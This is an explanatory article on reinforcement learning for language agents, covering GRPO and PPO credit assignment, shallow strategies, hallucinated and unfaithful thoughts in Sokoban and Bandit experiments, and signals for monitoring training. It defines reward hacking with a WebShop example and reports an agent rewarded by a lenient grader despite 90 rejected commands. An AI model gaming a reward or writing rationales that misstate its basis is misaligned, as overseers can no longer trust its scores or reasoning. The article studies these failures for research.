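# Shallow Strategies and Hallucinated Thoughts in Language Agents Trained by Reinforcement Learning

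## How language agents are trained by reinforcement

A language agent is a language model that acts in an environment, seeing the result of each action before choosing the next. The environment may be an online shop, a code repository or a puzzle on a grid. On its own, a language model only produces text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A program makes it an agent by reading part of that text as a command, carrying out the command and returning the result as new text. Developers often improve such agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the training algorithm updates the model's parameters to make the better attempts more probable.

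Many of these agents write out their reasoning before they act. Their reward usually depends only on whether they complete the task, not directly on the reasoning. As a result, an agent may settle on a shallow strategy, which earns reward by exploiting a regularity in the training tasks, or write hallucinated thoughts, which misstate its situation. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported both problems in small models they had trained on simple games.

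### One turn, one attempt

In Sokoban, for example, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The agent's observation is the grid written as lines of text, with one symbol each for walls, boxes, targets and the player. The model then writes a thought between "think" tags and an action between "answer" tags. The thought might be "the box is right of me and the target is beyond it", and the action "Right". The game reads the action, moves the player and prints the new grid, which is the observation for the next turn.

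"Thought" here means only the text written before an action, and implies nothing about what the model computes internally. *Self-Credit* (2026), a training method for long tasks, defines the agent's state as the original query plus every earlier thought, action and observation, so a false sentence in turn one is still part of the input in turn four.

A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including all its observations, thoughts, actions and rewards. Trajectories in the RAGEN experiments were short, with at most five turns and ten actions, but agents for practical work run much longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, gives a typical range of 10 to more than 100 turns and cites one software-engineering set-up that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

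### One training cycle

Wang and colleagues ran most of their experiments on a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Each cycle began with eight starting positions, and the model made 16 attempts at each, producing 128 trajectories. Attempts from the same position differed because the model samples its tokens at random. A program scored every trajectory, the training algorithm used the scores to update the model, and the updated model produced the next 128. Training ran for up to 200 cycles.

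Language agents are normally trained with an outcome reward, which depends only on whether, or how well, the agent completed the task. A process reward depends on intermediate steps or properties of the reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2025) gives the example of a mathematics problem, where checking only the final answer yields an outcome reward and also checking the steps of the proof yields a process reward. Outcome rewards are popular because a short program can often compute them, whereas a model that scores intermediate steps is typically harder to train.

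The outcome reward provides little detail. As *TRACE* (2026) points out, it arrives only after the attempt is over and does not identify the turns that made success more or less likely. It is also not based on the content of the thoughts. In the RAGEN set-up, the only direct pressure on the thoughts was a penalty of 0.1 for an output without the proper tags, and an agent can avoid that penalty by writing anything between the tags.

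### From scores to advantages

Training algorithms base how strongly they reinforce a trajectory on its advantage, which measures how much better it scored than some baseline. The raw score is a poor guide because a success means much more on a task that the agent nearly always fails than on one it always solves.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the developers of a mathematics model presented in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), takes its baseline from the other attempts at the same task. With $G$ attempts and rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

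$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Suppose four attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean add up to 0.75; dividing by four and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.43. The successful attempt gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each failure gets about −0.58. (Some software divides by three instead of four, which gives +1.5 and −0.5. *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026), a paper on video reasoning, writes out the version with four.)

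Under this formula, if all four attempts fail or all four succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the rewards for that task. When successes are rarer within a group, each one gets a larger advantage, and training reinforces it more strongly. A single success among 16 attempts, the group size in RAGEN, gets an advantage of about +3.87, whether it came from skill or luck.

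GRPO then gives every token in the attempt the same advantage. In the example, each token the agent wrote in the successful trajectory has a weight of +1.73, so the update tends to make the decisive move, the wasted moves, and any wrong thoughts all more probable. Zhang describes the opposite case, in which one bad tool call at turn three causes dozens of later correct actions to be penalized.

### PPO, the KL penalty and the entropy bonus

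The older and still common alternative is PPO, from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO gets its baseline from a critic, a learned model that predicts the reward still to come in an unfinished attempt. If the prediction rises after a push in Sokoban, the tokens of that push can receive a positive advantage of their own. PPO can therefore distinguish a good turn from a bad one within the same trajectory, at least when the critic is accurate. *DeepSeekMath* drops the critic because it is usually about as large as the model in training and is difficult to make accurate at every token when only the last token carries a reward.

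Both methods use clipping to discourage large updates. For each token, they compare its probability under the new model with its probability when the agent wrote it. With the usual setting of 0.2, once a token with a positive advantage has become 20% more probable, raising its probability further does not improve the training objective. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that clipping removes the incentive for larger changes but puts no hard bound on how far the model moves.

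Two more terms usually enter the objective. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, the successor to RAGEN, write it in outline as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[A] - \lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \lambda_H\, H(\pi_\theta)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model, usually the same model before reinforcement learning, and the two $\lambda$ values set the weight of each term.

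The KL penalty (for Kullback–Leibler divergence) grows as the model's token probabilities drift away from those of the reference model. It keeps the agent's writing close to ordinary language and makes overfitting to the reward harder. Its weight varies a lot in practice. DeepSeekMath uses 0.04, while the basic RAGEN runs use 0.001.

The entropy bonus rewards the model for spreading probability over several possible tokens. Without it, an agent that finds one passable continuation early may stop trying others and so never discover a better one. RAGEN again used a weight of 0.001.

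The KL penalty and the entropy bonus don't include the reward, so they keep acting on the model when every attempt at a task scores the same and the advantages vanish. RAGEN-2 links this situation to template collapse, in which reasoning still varies from sample to sample but no longer depends on the task.

### Four test environments

Much of the evidence on shallow strategies and false thoughts comes from the same few environments. Three are toy games, which are useful here because the true state of a small grid is known exactly, so anyone can check an agent's thoughts against it.

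The simplest task is the two-armed bandit. The agent sees two names, such as Phoenix and Dragon, and picks one. It is prompted to guess the rewards from what the names symbolise. Phoenix always gives a reward of 0.15. Dragon gives 1 with a probability of 25% and otherwise nothing, so it is the better choice, with an average reward of 0.25. But there is only one turn, so an agent that correctly picks Dragon still scores less than it would have with Phoenix three times out of four.

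Sokoban has no randomness, but many mistakes can't be undone. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there and the puzzle is lost. The standard RAGEN version has a six-by-six grid with one box. The agent earns +1 for a box on its target and +10 for finishing, and loses 1 for a box off target and 0.1 for every action. This reward is more detailed than one for success alone, but it still depends only on boxes and moves.

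In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a grid of slippery ice to reach a goal without falling into a hole. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. In RAGEN, a move goes the intended way only a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways, while in RAGEN-2 it goes the intended way 98% of the time. The chance that four moves in a row go as intended is about 1% in RAGEN and 92% in RAGEN-2. The two versions are nearly different games, so the papers' success rates on FrozenLake are not directly comparable.

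WebShop is the most realistic of the four. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, built a simulated store from 1.18 million Amazon products and collected 12,087 written shopping instructions. The agent can type a search or click a button, and moves between a search page, a results page, item pages and pages of further detail until it clicks "Buy". The reward for the purchase runs from 0 to 1:

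$$r = r_{\mathrm{type}} \cdot \frac{\text{attributes matched} + \text{options matched} + \text{price within limit}}{\text{attributes wanted} + \text{options wanted} + 1}$$

One instruction asks for black-and-blue sneakers that are good in rain, have puffy soles and cost under 90 dollars. It sets four requirements: two attributes (waterproof and soft sole), one option (the colour) and the price. An agent that buys waterproof sneakers in the right colour for 80 dollars, but with hard soles, meets three of the four requirements and scores 0.75. The factor $r_{\mathrm{type}}$ lowers the reward when the agent buys the wrong kind of product altogether. Only a score of 1 counts as a success.

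### What counts as shallow, and what counts as hallucinated

A shallow strategy earns reward on the training tasks by relying on a regularity or habit, and fails when the regularity changes. An untrained baseline in WebShop illustrates this. Yao and colleagues wrote a fixed rule that pastes the whole instruction into the search box, opens the first result and buys it without choosing any options. The rule averaged 45.6 points out of 100 but fully satisfied only 9.6% of the instructions, while their best learned agent averaged 62.4 points and fully satisfied 28.7%. Nearly all of the rule's points come from the search engine's tendency to put suitable products near the top. If the results were shuffled, the rule would presumably lose most of those points. An agent in training could learn the same habit, and its average reward would still look reasonable.

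A simple strategy is not necessarily shallow. In FrozenLake, walking straight to the goal is correct if no holes are in the way. The strategy is shallow if the agent does not adjust when holes move into its path, but this is a fair test only if the change appears somewhere in what the agent observes.

A hallucinated thought contains a false statement about the environment or what the action will do. It is easy to confuse with other errors in thoughts, so an invented example of each helps to tell them apart.

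- Thought against environment: the agent writes "the box is on my left" when the grid shows it on the right.
- Thought against action: the agent writes "I should go left" and then issues the command Right.
- Thought against the real cause of the action: the agent writes "I pick Dragon because dragons suggest big, risky prizes", but it would have picked Dragon after any thought whatsoever.

A hallucinated thought is one that does not match the environment. A thought can also contradict the action or have no influence on it, and these problems can occur separately. For example, "The box is on my right, so I push right" may be true and fit the action, but it had no influence if the model would have pushed right with the thought deleted. Readers need the grid to catch a false statement, but they can catch a contradiction between thought and action from the transcript alone. Testing for influence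 requires changing the thought and seeing whether the action changes too. Researchers discuss this influence as "faithfulness," which Wang and colleagues describe as whether a rationale reflects the true basis of a decision or is a plausible story told afterwards.

Reward hacking is a different problem. Murphy uses the term for an agent that maximises the specified reward in ways people consider undesirable, and attributes this to a badly specified reward. The term is more useful when limited to cases where the agent exploits a fault in the scoring, because a broad reading of Murphy's definition could also cover shallow strategies, which are undesirable too.

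WebShop can illustrate the difference between reward hacking and a shallow strategy. Butter and plant-based meat may both be labeled "cruelty-free" and "non-GMO" and come in the same pack size, so the reward includes a factor for product type. If that factor failed, an agent sent to buy butter could learn to buy plant-based meat and still get full marks. That would be reward hacking, because the score would be wrong. If the first search result were nearly always the right butter in the training tasks, an agent could instead learn to always buy the first result. This would be a shallow strategy, but the score would be correct because the customer would get the right butter. Repairing the scoring program would fix the first problem but not the second, which requires training tasks where the first result is often wrong.

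## How a reward for success alone produces shallow strategies and false thoughts

Even a correct score can produce shallow strategies and false thoughts, because training applies the score to everything the agent wrote during the attempt, including text that had no effect on the result.

### Shared credit

Suppose an agent makes 16 attempts at one Sokoban position. It starts eight of them with a true thought about where the box is and eight with a false one, and the thought makes no difference to its moves. One attempt from each half succeeds. If success earns 1 and failure 0, GRPO gives each success an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38.

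The false thought in the successful attempt gets the full +2.65, which makes it more probable. But the seven failures that started with a false thought contribute −0.38 each, or −2.65 together, so the total is zero. If both successes had happened to start with false thoughts, the totals would have been about +3.0 for the false thoughts and −3.0 for the true ones.

Shared credit does not inherently favour false thoughts. A false thought can be reinforced by luck in a single update, but over many updates, training favours thoughts that tend to occur together with success. A thought, whether true or false, gains lasting support only if it leads to better moves. "The box is on my left" may be wrong, but the reward reinforces it if it makes the agent walk left and walking left is the correct move.

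The same arithmetic applies to whether the model thinks at all. If attempts with thoughts succeed no more often than attempts without them, the reward does nothing to preserve the thoughts. Only weaker pressures remain, such as the KL penalty for drifting from the original model. *Improving Visual Reasoning with Iterative Evidence Refinement* (2026) reports that a model that reasons about images tended to write empty think tags when it received no bonus for the content of its thoughts.

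PPO's critic gives each token its own advantage, but this doesn't solve the problem. In the settings that Wang and colleagues used for RAGEN, a token's advantage is the total reward still to come minus the critic's prediction at that point, so an unexpected success in the last turn raises the advantage of every token in the first turn. Even a perfect critic would predict only reward, so the tokens of a false thought would get a lower advantage only if the thought made success less likely.

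### A solved puzzle with two false thoughts

Wang and colleagues print one Sokoban attempt that succeeded in three turns despite bad reasoning. It started from this position, where P is the player, X the box, O the target and # a wall:

```
######
#___O#
#__X_#
###P##
######
```

The solution is to push the box up, walk round to its left side and push it right.

| Turn | Part of the thought | Actual position | Command |
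|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I need to move right and push the target" | Box directly above the player, wall to the right | Right, Right, Up |
| 2 | "move left and push the box on the left" | Box directly above the player | Left, Left, Up |
| 3 | "move right and push the box on the right" | Box two squares to the right, target just beyond it | Right, Right, Up |

The first thought is false, since the player was nowhere near the target and nobody can push a target in Sokoban. Both moves to the right hit the wall. Only the final Up had any effect, and it happened to push the box into the target's row.

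The second thought gives the wrong position for the box, but moving left was correct because the player had to get behind the box. The third thought is true. The second Right pushed the box onto the target, and the last Up was unnecessary.

The rewards for the three turns were −0.3, −0.3 and +1.0, a total of +0.4. An attempt that never gets the box onto the target receives only penalties, so in a group of mostly failed attempts this one would have a clearly positive advantage. GRPO would give the plan to push the target as much credit as the correct thought in turn three.

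The commands are also suspiciously alike. The agent issued the same command in turns one and three, and its mirror image in turn two. An agent that habitually moves sideways twice and then up could have produced all three without reading the grid. That habit would be a shallow strategy, but one attempt isn't enough to show that the agent has it. Each thought also agrees with the command that follows it, so a reader who compared only thoughts with actions would find nothing wrong.

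Larger models can make similar mistakes. Wang and colleagues also show a model with seven billion parameters (7B) solving a puzzle that had only one box, even though it planned to move the "second box" in turn two and the "last box" in turn three. In FrozenLake, another 7B attempt earned a high reward despite a poor command because the agent slipped in a helpful direction.

### Shrinking thoughts and the Echo Trap

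The agents in RAGEN also wrote less and less as training went on. Wang and colleagues measured the length in tokens at three points, both for normal agents and for agents trained to answer without thinking first:

| Task | Start | After 100 cycles | After 200 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 66.0 | 25.6 | 17.6 |
| Bandit, no thoughts | 12.7 | 12.4 | 12.4 |
| Reversed Bandit | 68.8 | 33.7 | 30.7 |
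| Reversed Bandit, no thoughts | 12.7 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| Sokoban | 307.1 | 104.6 | 89.5 |
| Sokoban, no thoughts | 68.6 | 55.3 | 60.0 |

The paper labels these numbers as the length of the thoughts, but it also reports them for agents without thoughts, and elsewhere it gives the same 89.5 as the length of the whole response. The counts therefore probably include the answer and its tags. Subtracting the counts for agents without thoughts gives a rough estimate of the length of the thoughts alone, which fell from about 53 tokens to 5 in Bandit and from about 240 to 30 in Sokoban.

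Wang and colleagues suspect that the cause is the sparse, delayed reward in multi-turn tasks, which often fails to distinguish coherent reasoning from successful trial and error. That can't be the whole explanation, because Bandit has only one turn and an immediate reward, and its outputs still shrank by 73%, about as much as Sokoban's 71%.

A simpler explanation for both tasks is that the thoughts had stopped increasing the reward. In Sokoban, agents trained without thoughts did about as well. The reversed Bandit also supports this explanation. There the better arm's name suggests the safer choice, so the obvious association is misleading, and the thoughts stayed longer.

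The content of the Bandit thoughts changed as well. At step 0, one output associated Dragon with patience, strength and reliability, and Phoenix with speed, agility and creativity. In another, the agent reasoned that the names might imply different reward distributions and concluded that Phoenix probably had the higher average reward. By step 150, the printed examples were nearly identical. In one, the agent wrote "My initial intention is to pick arm Dragon" and then repeated the choice as its first action. Another mentioned "analyzing both arms" but contained no analysis.

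Wang and colleagues call this pattern the Echo Trap. The agent repeats reasoning that earned reward locally, and its outputs become less diverse. The researchers compare this to how models degrade when trained on their own output. They also found warning signs in the training statistics, often before performance fell.

Dragon is the better arm, so the agent in these examples made the right decision. Its late thoughts no longer include reasons, but they are not hallucinated, because they contain no claims about the game that could be false.

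Luck may explain how one stock phrase came to dominate. Once all 16 attempts choose Dragon, about four earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. The winners then have an advantage of about +1.73 and the losers −0.58, although they all made the same choice. Each update makes whichever wording happened to appear in the winning attempts more likely. These effects cancel on average, but not exactly in any one run, and a wording that has become common has more chances to appear among the next winners. This explanation of the Echo Trap is plausible, but Wang and colleagues did not test it.

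### How strong the RAGEN evidence is

Wang and colleagues measured the shrinking outputs over whole training runs, but they show false thoughts only in a handful of printed attempts and do not report how often the agents wrote such thoughts.

They also give no rate from before training, when a half-billion-parameter model probably already misread grids of symbols often. The Sokoban attempt therefore shows that a reward for success can reinforce false thoughts, but not that training made them more common.

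The agents had also hardly learned the task. Wang and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised training, in which a model imitates solved examples, in this case 1,000 solutions found by a search program. The supervised agent solved 74.6% of Sokoban puzzles, while the agent trained with their stabilised version of reinforcement learning solved 20.3%. GPT-4o, with no training on the game, solved 27.7%. The reinforcement learning agent failed about four in five puzzles, so it may have written false thoughts simply because it did not understand the puzzle.

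In FrozenLake the gap almost disappeared, at 23% against 21.8%. The ice there is so slippery that even good plans often fail.

The supervised examples contained actions but no thoughts. A small model can evidently choose most of its Sokoban moves well without writing any reasoning, so it is less surprising that the reasoning faded during reinforcement learning.

Scale alone did not fix these problems in 2025 experiments. In RAGEN, 3B and 7B models did much better than the smallest model in Bandit, and the 3B model also did much better in WebShop, but larger models did only marginally better in Sokoban and FrozenLake. *GTR* (Wei, Yang et al., 2025) trained 7B and 13B agents that see images as well as text. In one task, the agent had to combine playing cards into a formula worth 24. When the reward depended only on actions, the agents' thoughts soon became repetitive and often wrong. One agent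 wrote that it should append "10" to the formula, and then did so, at different stages of different hands.

Wei and colleagues call this "thought collapse". The 13B model developed it too, and doubling the training from 15,000 to 30,000 steps did not help. The repetitive thoughts led to invalid actions and negative rewards, whereas a shallow strategy earns reward in training, so unstable training is a more likely explanation than a shallow strategy.

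### When reward alone makes thinking worthwhile

In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) use a mathematical model they call a thought MDP to explain why an agent would learn to write useful thoughts if nobody rewards thoughts directly. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard description of a task in reinforcement learning, made up of states, actions, rewards and rules for how actions change the state. A discount factor γ, such as 0.9, makes a reward worth less for every step the agent waits for it.

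Hanna and Corrado add thought states and thought actions. A thought action changes the thought state $\tau$ but leaves the environment state $s$ as it is, earns nothing and takes up one step. In a language model, the thought state is the text that the grader ignores, and writing more of it is a thought action. They make three assumptions:

- A thought action always leads to the same new thought state.
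- Rewards are never negative. Otherwise an agent could think merely to put off a penalty.
- The agent can reach a positive reward from every state.

Their first result is that an optimal policy never thinks. If a policy thinks for $k$ steps before taking a good action, the delay multiplies the value of that action by $\gamma^k$, so taking it immediately would have been better.

Thinking can still pay while the policy is imperfect. Let $v_\pi(s,\tau)$ be the discounted reward that the current policy $\pi$ expects from state $s$ with thought state $\tau$, and let $\tau'$ be the thought state after one more thought. A step of policy improvement picks the option with the highest value under the current policy. The agent therefore starts to think only if

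$$\gamma\, v_\pi(s,\tau') > q_\pi(s,\tau,a) \quad \text{for every action } a$$

where $q_\pi(s,\tau,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ right away. One of those actions is what the policy does already, so the inequality implies $v_\pi(s,\tau') > v_\pi(s,\tau)$. This is their theorem: reward selects a thought only if the existing policy already does better after it. What reinforcement learning can make of thinking therefore depends on the model it starts from.

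For example, suppose the best immediate action is worth 0.2 and the policy would earn 0.5 after a thought. With γ = 0.9, thinking first is worth 0.45, so the agent thinks. If training later raises the value of acting immediately to 0.47, the agent acts without thinking. Hanna and Corrado show this sequence in a corridor of ten squares. They gave the agent two thought states. In the first it walked away from the goal, and in the second it walked towards it. After one round of improvement, the agent switched to the second thought state and then walked. After four rounds it skipped the thought when it was close to the goal, and after ten it always skipped the thought.

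An experiment tested whether real language models meet the theorem's condition by asking 11 open models to add five four-digit numbers. Without any working, no model got more than 7.2% right. When the prompt also contained the partial sums, accuracy ranged from 28.5% to 96.1%. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy, for example, rose from 5.1% to 96.1%.

This experiment shows that the models could use correct intermediate steps when given them, but not that they would produce such steps on their own. Hanna and Corrado supplied the correct partial sums, so the models only had to do the last addition, and they did not then train the models by reinforcement learning.

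An agent must happen to write a helpful thought before reward can reinforce it. For tasks with a goal and no randomness, Hanna and Corrado also show that thinking can make exploration easier when $p_c \cdot p_1 > p_0$. Here $p_c$ is the chance of writing the helpful thought, $p_1$ the chance of reaching the goal after it, and $p_0$ the chance of reaching the goal without it (strictly, all three are lower bounds). If a thought raises success from 10% to 60% but the model writes it only 5% of the time, the product is 3%, which is below 10%, so the condition fails.

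### What the theory predicts for the RAGEN tasks

Bandit is the clearest case. A short thought about the names may help at first if it makes the agent more likely to pick the better arm. Once the agent picks that arm without thinking, further thoughts add nothing. The theory predicts that thoughts will help early and shorten later, which fits the measured lengths. It also fits the reversed Bandit, where the model initially favors the wrong arm and thoughts could remain useful for longer.

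In Sokoban, the prediction depends on how accurately the model reads the grid. If its thoughts put the box in the wrong place about as often as the right one, thinking will not improve its moves, and the reward will not favour thinking. A model that described the position correctly and acted on that description should keep producing thoughts at least until it could choose moves directly. Developers can check this before training by comparing the model's success rate with and without its own thoughts.

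The theory fits Sokoban only approximately, because the game breaks two of its assumptions. Sokoban's rewards include penalties, and once a box is stuck in a corner, the agent can no longer finish the puzzle. RAGEN also set γ to 1, so delaying a reward by thinking did not reduce its value. The proof that optimal policies never think therefore doesn't hold, because an agent that thinks and one that doesn't can do equally well. The theory can explain why the reward did not preserve the thoughts, but not what made them shorter.

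RAGEN's method of averaging over tokens may be one cause. It divides each trajectory's contribution by its length, so training reinforces each token in a short success more strongly than each token in a long one. But it also penalizes each token in a short failure more strongly, so the net effect could favor either shorter or longer trajectories.

In the theorem, a thought state is valuable if the policy gets more reward after it, whether the text is true, false or meaningless. In the Sokoban attempt, the false claim in turn two came before the correct walk around the box. If claims like that reliably led to such moves, reinforcement learning would tend to keep them.

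Shorter thoughts are not always worse. Hanna and Corrado trained a small non-language agent to visit two corners of a grid in order, after it had learned to visit each one separately. It could output "A" or "B" as a thought, which triggered the matching skill. Thoughts fell from about 30% of its steps to 15%, or about two in a 14-step episode. By the end of training, it had dropped the useless thoughts and wrote only "A" before walking to the first corner and "B" before walking to the second.

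### Larger agents in 2026

Experiments on larger agents show that outcome rewards can make reasoning longer as well as shorter. In *SETA*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to carry out command-line tasks, rewarding it for the fraction of tests passed, with a bonus for passing all of them. The model started in a mode that writes no separate reasoning, but during training it wrote more per turn and began to plan before giving commands.

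In one example, the agent had to set up a web server. The trained agent passed all eight tests and adapted to specific errors, such as a missing system service. The untrained model passed only one test, both without reasoning and with it, although it wrote about 11 times as much text with reasoning switched on. This is a single task, but it suggests that the trained agent benefited from the content of what it wrote as well as the length.

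In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) saw reasoning per turn grow on one kind of task and shrink on another during the same training run. They trained Qwen3.8-27B on several kinds of task at once and compared the first 20 steps with steps 180 to 200. When the agent was fixing bugs in existing software, its reasoning grew from about 343 to 492 tokens per turn. When it was building new features, its reasoning shrank from about 338 to 181 tokens per turn, while the number of turns rose from 77 to 111. Multiplying the averages suggests that total reasoning per attempt nearly doubled for bug fixes and fell by about a quarter for new features.

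Length per turn and length per attempt can therefore move in opposite directions. *T1* (2026) reports that a command-line agent went from 10.4 to 20.7 turns per attempt, while the total length rose from 11,500 to about 18,300 tokens. The agent wrote and read more overall, but about 20% less per turn. Its reward was denser than a single score for success, and the total includes more than thoughts.

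Two studies of models that answer questions without acting found very different outcomes. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), ordinary GRPO training shortened responses almost to nothing. In *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026), a 4B model trained on correctness and format became more accurate, but also repeated and rechecked its answers more after finding them. Usefulness alone doesn't easily explain this increase, but shared credit could, since the redundant text in a correct attempt gets the same advantage as the working that led to the answer.

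Better thoughts can also go unrewarded because the agent can't use the information they lead to. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) followed 7B agents that had to gather information before answering. Their rewards rose, but they did not learn to gather more information. They used the information they had so poorly that asking a good question barely increased their reward. When a stronger model or a fixed rule interpreted the same observations, informative actions were much more closely tied to reward.

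Shared credit should affect actions as well as thoughts, and actions are easier to grade. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-4B before and after GRPO training by giving both versions the same intermediate positions. In FrozenLake, where the exact value of every move could be calculated, the trained agent chose better than the untrained one in only 42.8% of positions. In a coding task, the figure was 46.8%. During the coding training, the reward per attempt rose by 0.331 while the average quality of single steps fell by 0.097.

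The trained agent recovered better from mistakes. After a deliberate error, it chose better than the original agent in about two thirds of positions in both tasks, as we would expect if training reinforces mistakes together with the recoveries that follow them. But Zhu and colleagues found that varying the number of turns the agent was allowed largely stopped the decline in step quality, even with the same kind of reward. Shared credit seems to do the most harm when an agent has plenty of time to repair its mistakes.

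The most dramatic example comes from an earlier run by Zhang and colleagues on Qwen3.5-27B. The agent called tools by writing commands in a fixed format, and a language model graded the attempts too leniently. At step 93, one attempt got full marks even though the software had rejected 90 malformed commands over 144 turns. By step 95, every attempt at that type of task contained rejected commands, which affected 94.3% of turns.

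Zhang and colleagues went back to an earlier version of the model and subtracted 0.1 for each format error, but training broke down again. Shorter limits on turns and text also failed to keep it stable. They finally succeeded by ending an attempt with zero reward at the first malformed command, after which training stayed stable until step 270. That remedy requires a program that can recognise the error immediately, which is easy for a malformed command but much harder for a false thought.

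## What to measure while the agent is training

Going back to an earlier version of the model, as Zhang and colleagues did, works only if someone notices the failure and has saved a version from before it. Training for longer may not help. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026; not the Wang who worked on RAGEN) trained Qwen3 agents on simulated household tasks and also rewarded them for predicting their next observation. The agents became excellent at predicting, but their success rate at the tasks fell to zero. The smallest agent did not recover after 120 more training steps, and another did not recover after the calculation that had caused the collapse was switched off.

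Most warning signals take almost no extra computation. The mean and spread of rewards come from the scores, the gradient norm comes from the update, and thought length and format validity come from the text. Entropy takes slightly more computation. Input dependence takes the most, because the model has to score its own thoughts again.

### Mean reward and the spread of rewards

Mean reward shows whether the agent is improving at whatever the scoring program measures. It usually drops only after training has already harmed the agent, and it can rise while the agent gets worse. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports this for a 30B model. Over four successive rounds of training, the model's average reward rose from 0.24 to 0.66, while its average score on separate agent tasks stayed near 51 for three rounds and then fell to 22.7. Developers therefore need to test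 the agent regularly on tasks that the training reward does not cover.

The spread is the standard deviation of the rewards for several attempts at the same task. In RAGEN, Wang and colleagues found that it often changed before the mean did, but the timing varied a lot between tasks trained with PPO:

| Task | Spread of rewards | Mean reward | Gradient spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | Drops sharply at step 40 | Collapses at step 90 | Step 90 |
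| Bandit | Lowest near step 70 | Peaks at step 120 | Step 170 |
| Sokoban | Falls near step 10 | Falls near step 10 | Step 110 |

In FrozenLake the spread gave 50 steps of warning, while performance was still close to its best. The spread can fall while the mean holds steady. For example, an agent that succeeds half the time from every starting position has a spread of 0.5 within each group. An agent that always succeeds from half the positions and never from the others has the same mean but a spread of zero. A falling spread with a steady mean suggests that the agent's results are moving towards the second pattern, in which it learns little from further attempts at the same position.

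The Bandit result is less convincing as a warning. An agent that always picks Phoenix gets the same reward every time, so its spread is zero, while one that always picks Dragon has a spread of 0.43. The low point near step 70 may mean only that the agent preferred Phoenix before it learned to pick Dragon. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' description of the agent as choosing the stable reward at first.

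In Sokoban, the spread gave no warning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, gives 30 to 100 steps as the typical warning time for a set of signals that includes reward spread, entropy and gradient norm. The FrozenLake run fits that range, but the Sokoban run shows that the warning is not reliable. The guide also advises developers to set alarm thresholds before a run starts, which is sensible because almost any fluctuation looks meaningful afterwards.

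In RAGEN-2, Wang and colleagues used such a threshold. They stopped a run if the reward variance (the square of the spread) stayed below 10% of its early level for five cycles in a row, or if success on held-out tasks stayed below 1% for five tests in a row. The variance rule would also stop an agent that had learned to solve every task, so the mean reward should be checked too.

### Gradient norm

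The gradient norm measures the size of the update that a batch of attempts produces. After a spike, even a small step can change the model drastically, and Wang and colleagues found in RAGEN that recovery was then unlikely, so a spike is a good reason to stop and go back to an earlier version. It is a poor early warning, though, because in FrozenLake the spike coincided with the collapse of the mean reward, and in Sokoban it came about 100 steps after the mean had fallen. This comparison assumes that the spikes and the rewards come from the same PPO runs, which the paper does not specify.

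A gradient norm close to zero is also a bad sign. In the fifth round of the 30B experiment, the four attempts at each task became nearly identical, so all the advantages vanished. The norm fell from about 0.15 to about 0.003, and the model stopped learning the task.

The gradient norm can look normal even when the agent is not learning from its rewards, because the KL penalty and the entropy bonus also contribute to the update.

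### Thought length and format validity

Thought length is easy to log, but it can't distinguish template collapse from an agent learning to act directly, since useful thoughts can shrink too. In RAGEN-2, Wang and colleagues plotted eight training runs, on tasks ranging from Sokoban to robot control, and the reasoning became shorter in all of them. They treat this as a sign of template collapse, but one of the eight, a Sokoban run, used the filter they designed to prevent it.

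An average can also hide that some outputs no longer contain any thoughts. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026), which covers fine-tuning in general rather than agents, recommends counting the outputs that contain a valid reasoning trace and calculating accuracy separately for them. If that accuracy holds steady while the count falls, the model is leaving out its reasoning more often rather than reasoning worse. A score for final answers alone cannot distinguish missing reasoning from worse reasoning.

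Format validity is the share of outputs that the program can read, with the right tags and a legal action. It is most informative when it falls. In the earlier Maco-RL run on a 27B model, for example, rejected commands had spread to nearly every turn just before training broke down.

High validity means much less. Li, Im and Li (2026), in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, found that validity shot up in the opening steps of training and then stayed near its ceiling, so it had little left to show about the rest of the run. The agents that collapsed in the dark-room experiments were actually tidier than healthy ones. Wang replayed 12 episodes with a collapsed 1.7B agent and 12 with a healthy agent of the same size:

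| | Healthy agent | Collapsed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid actions | 17.3% | 0.5% |
| Actions that repeat the previous one | 21% | 93% |
| Locations visited per episode | 4.6 | 1.25 |

The collapsed agent solved nothing. A count of repeated actions costs no more than a format check and would have exposed the problem immediately.

### Entropy

Entropy, which the entropy bonus rewards, measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. It is zero if the model is certain of the next token and about 0.69, using natural logarithms, if the probability is split evenly between two tokens. Training software averages entropy over all the tokens the agent writes.

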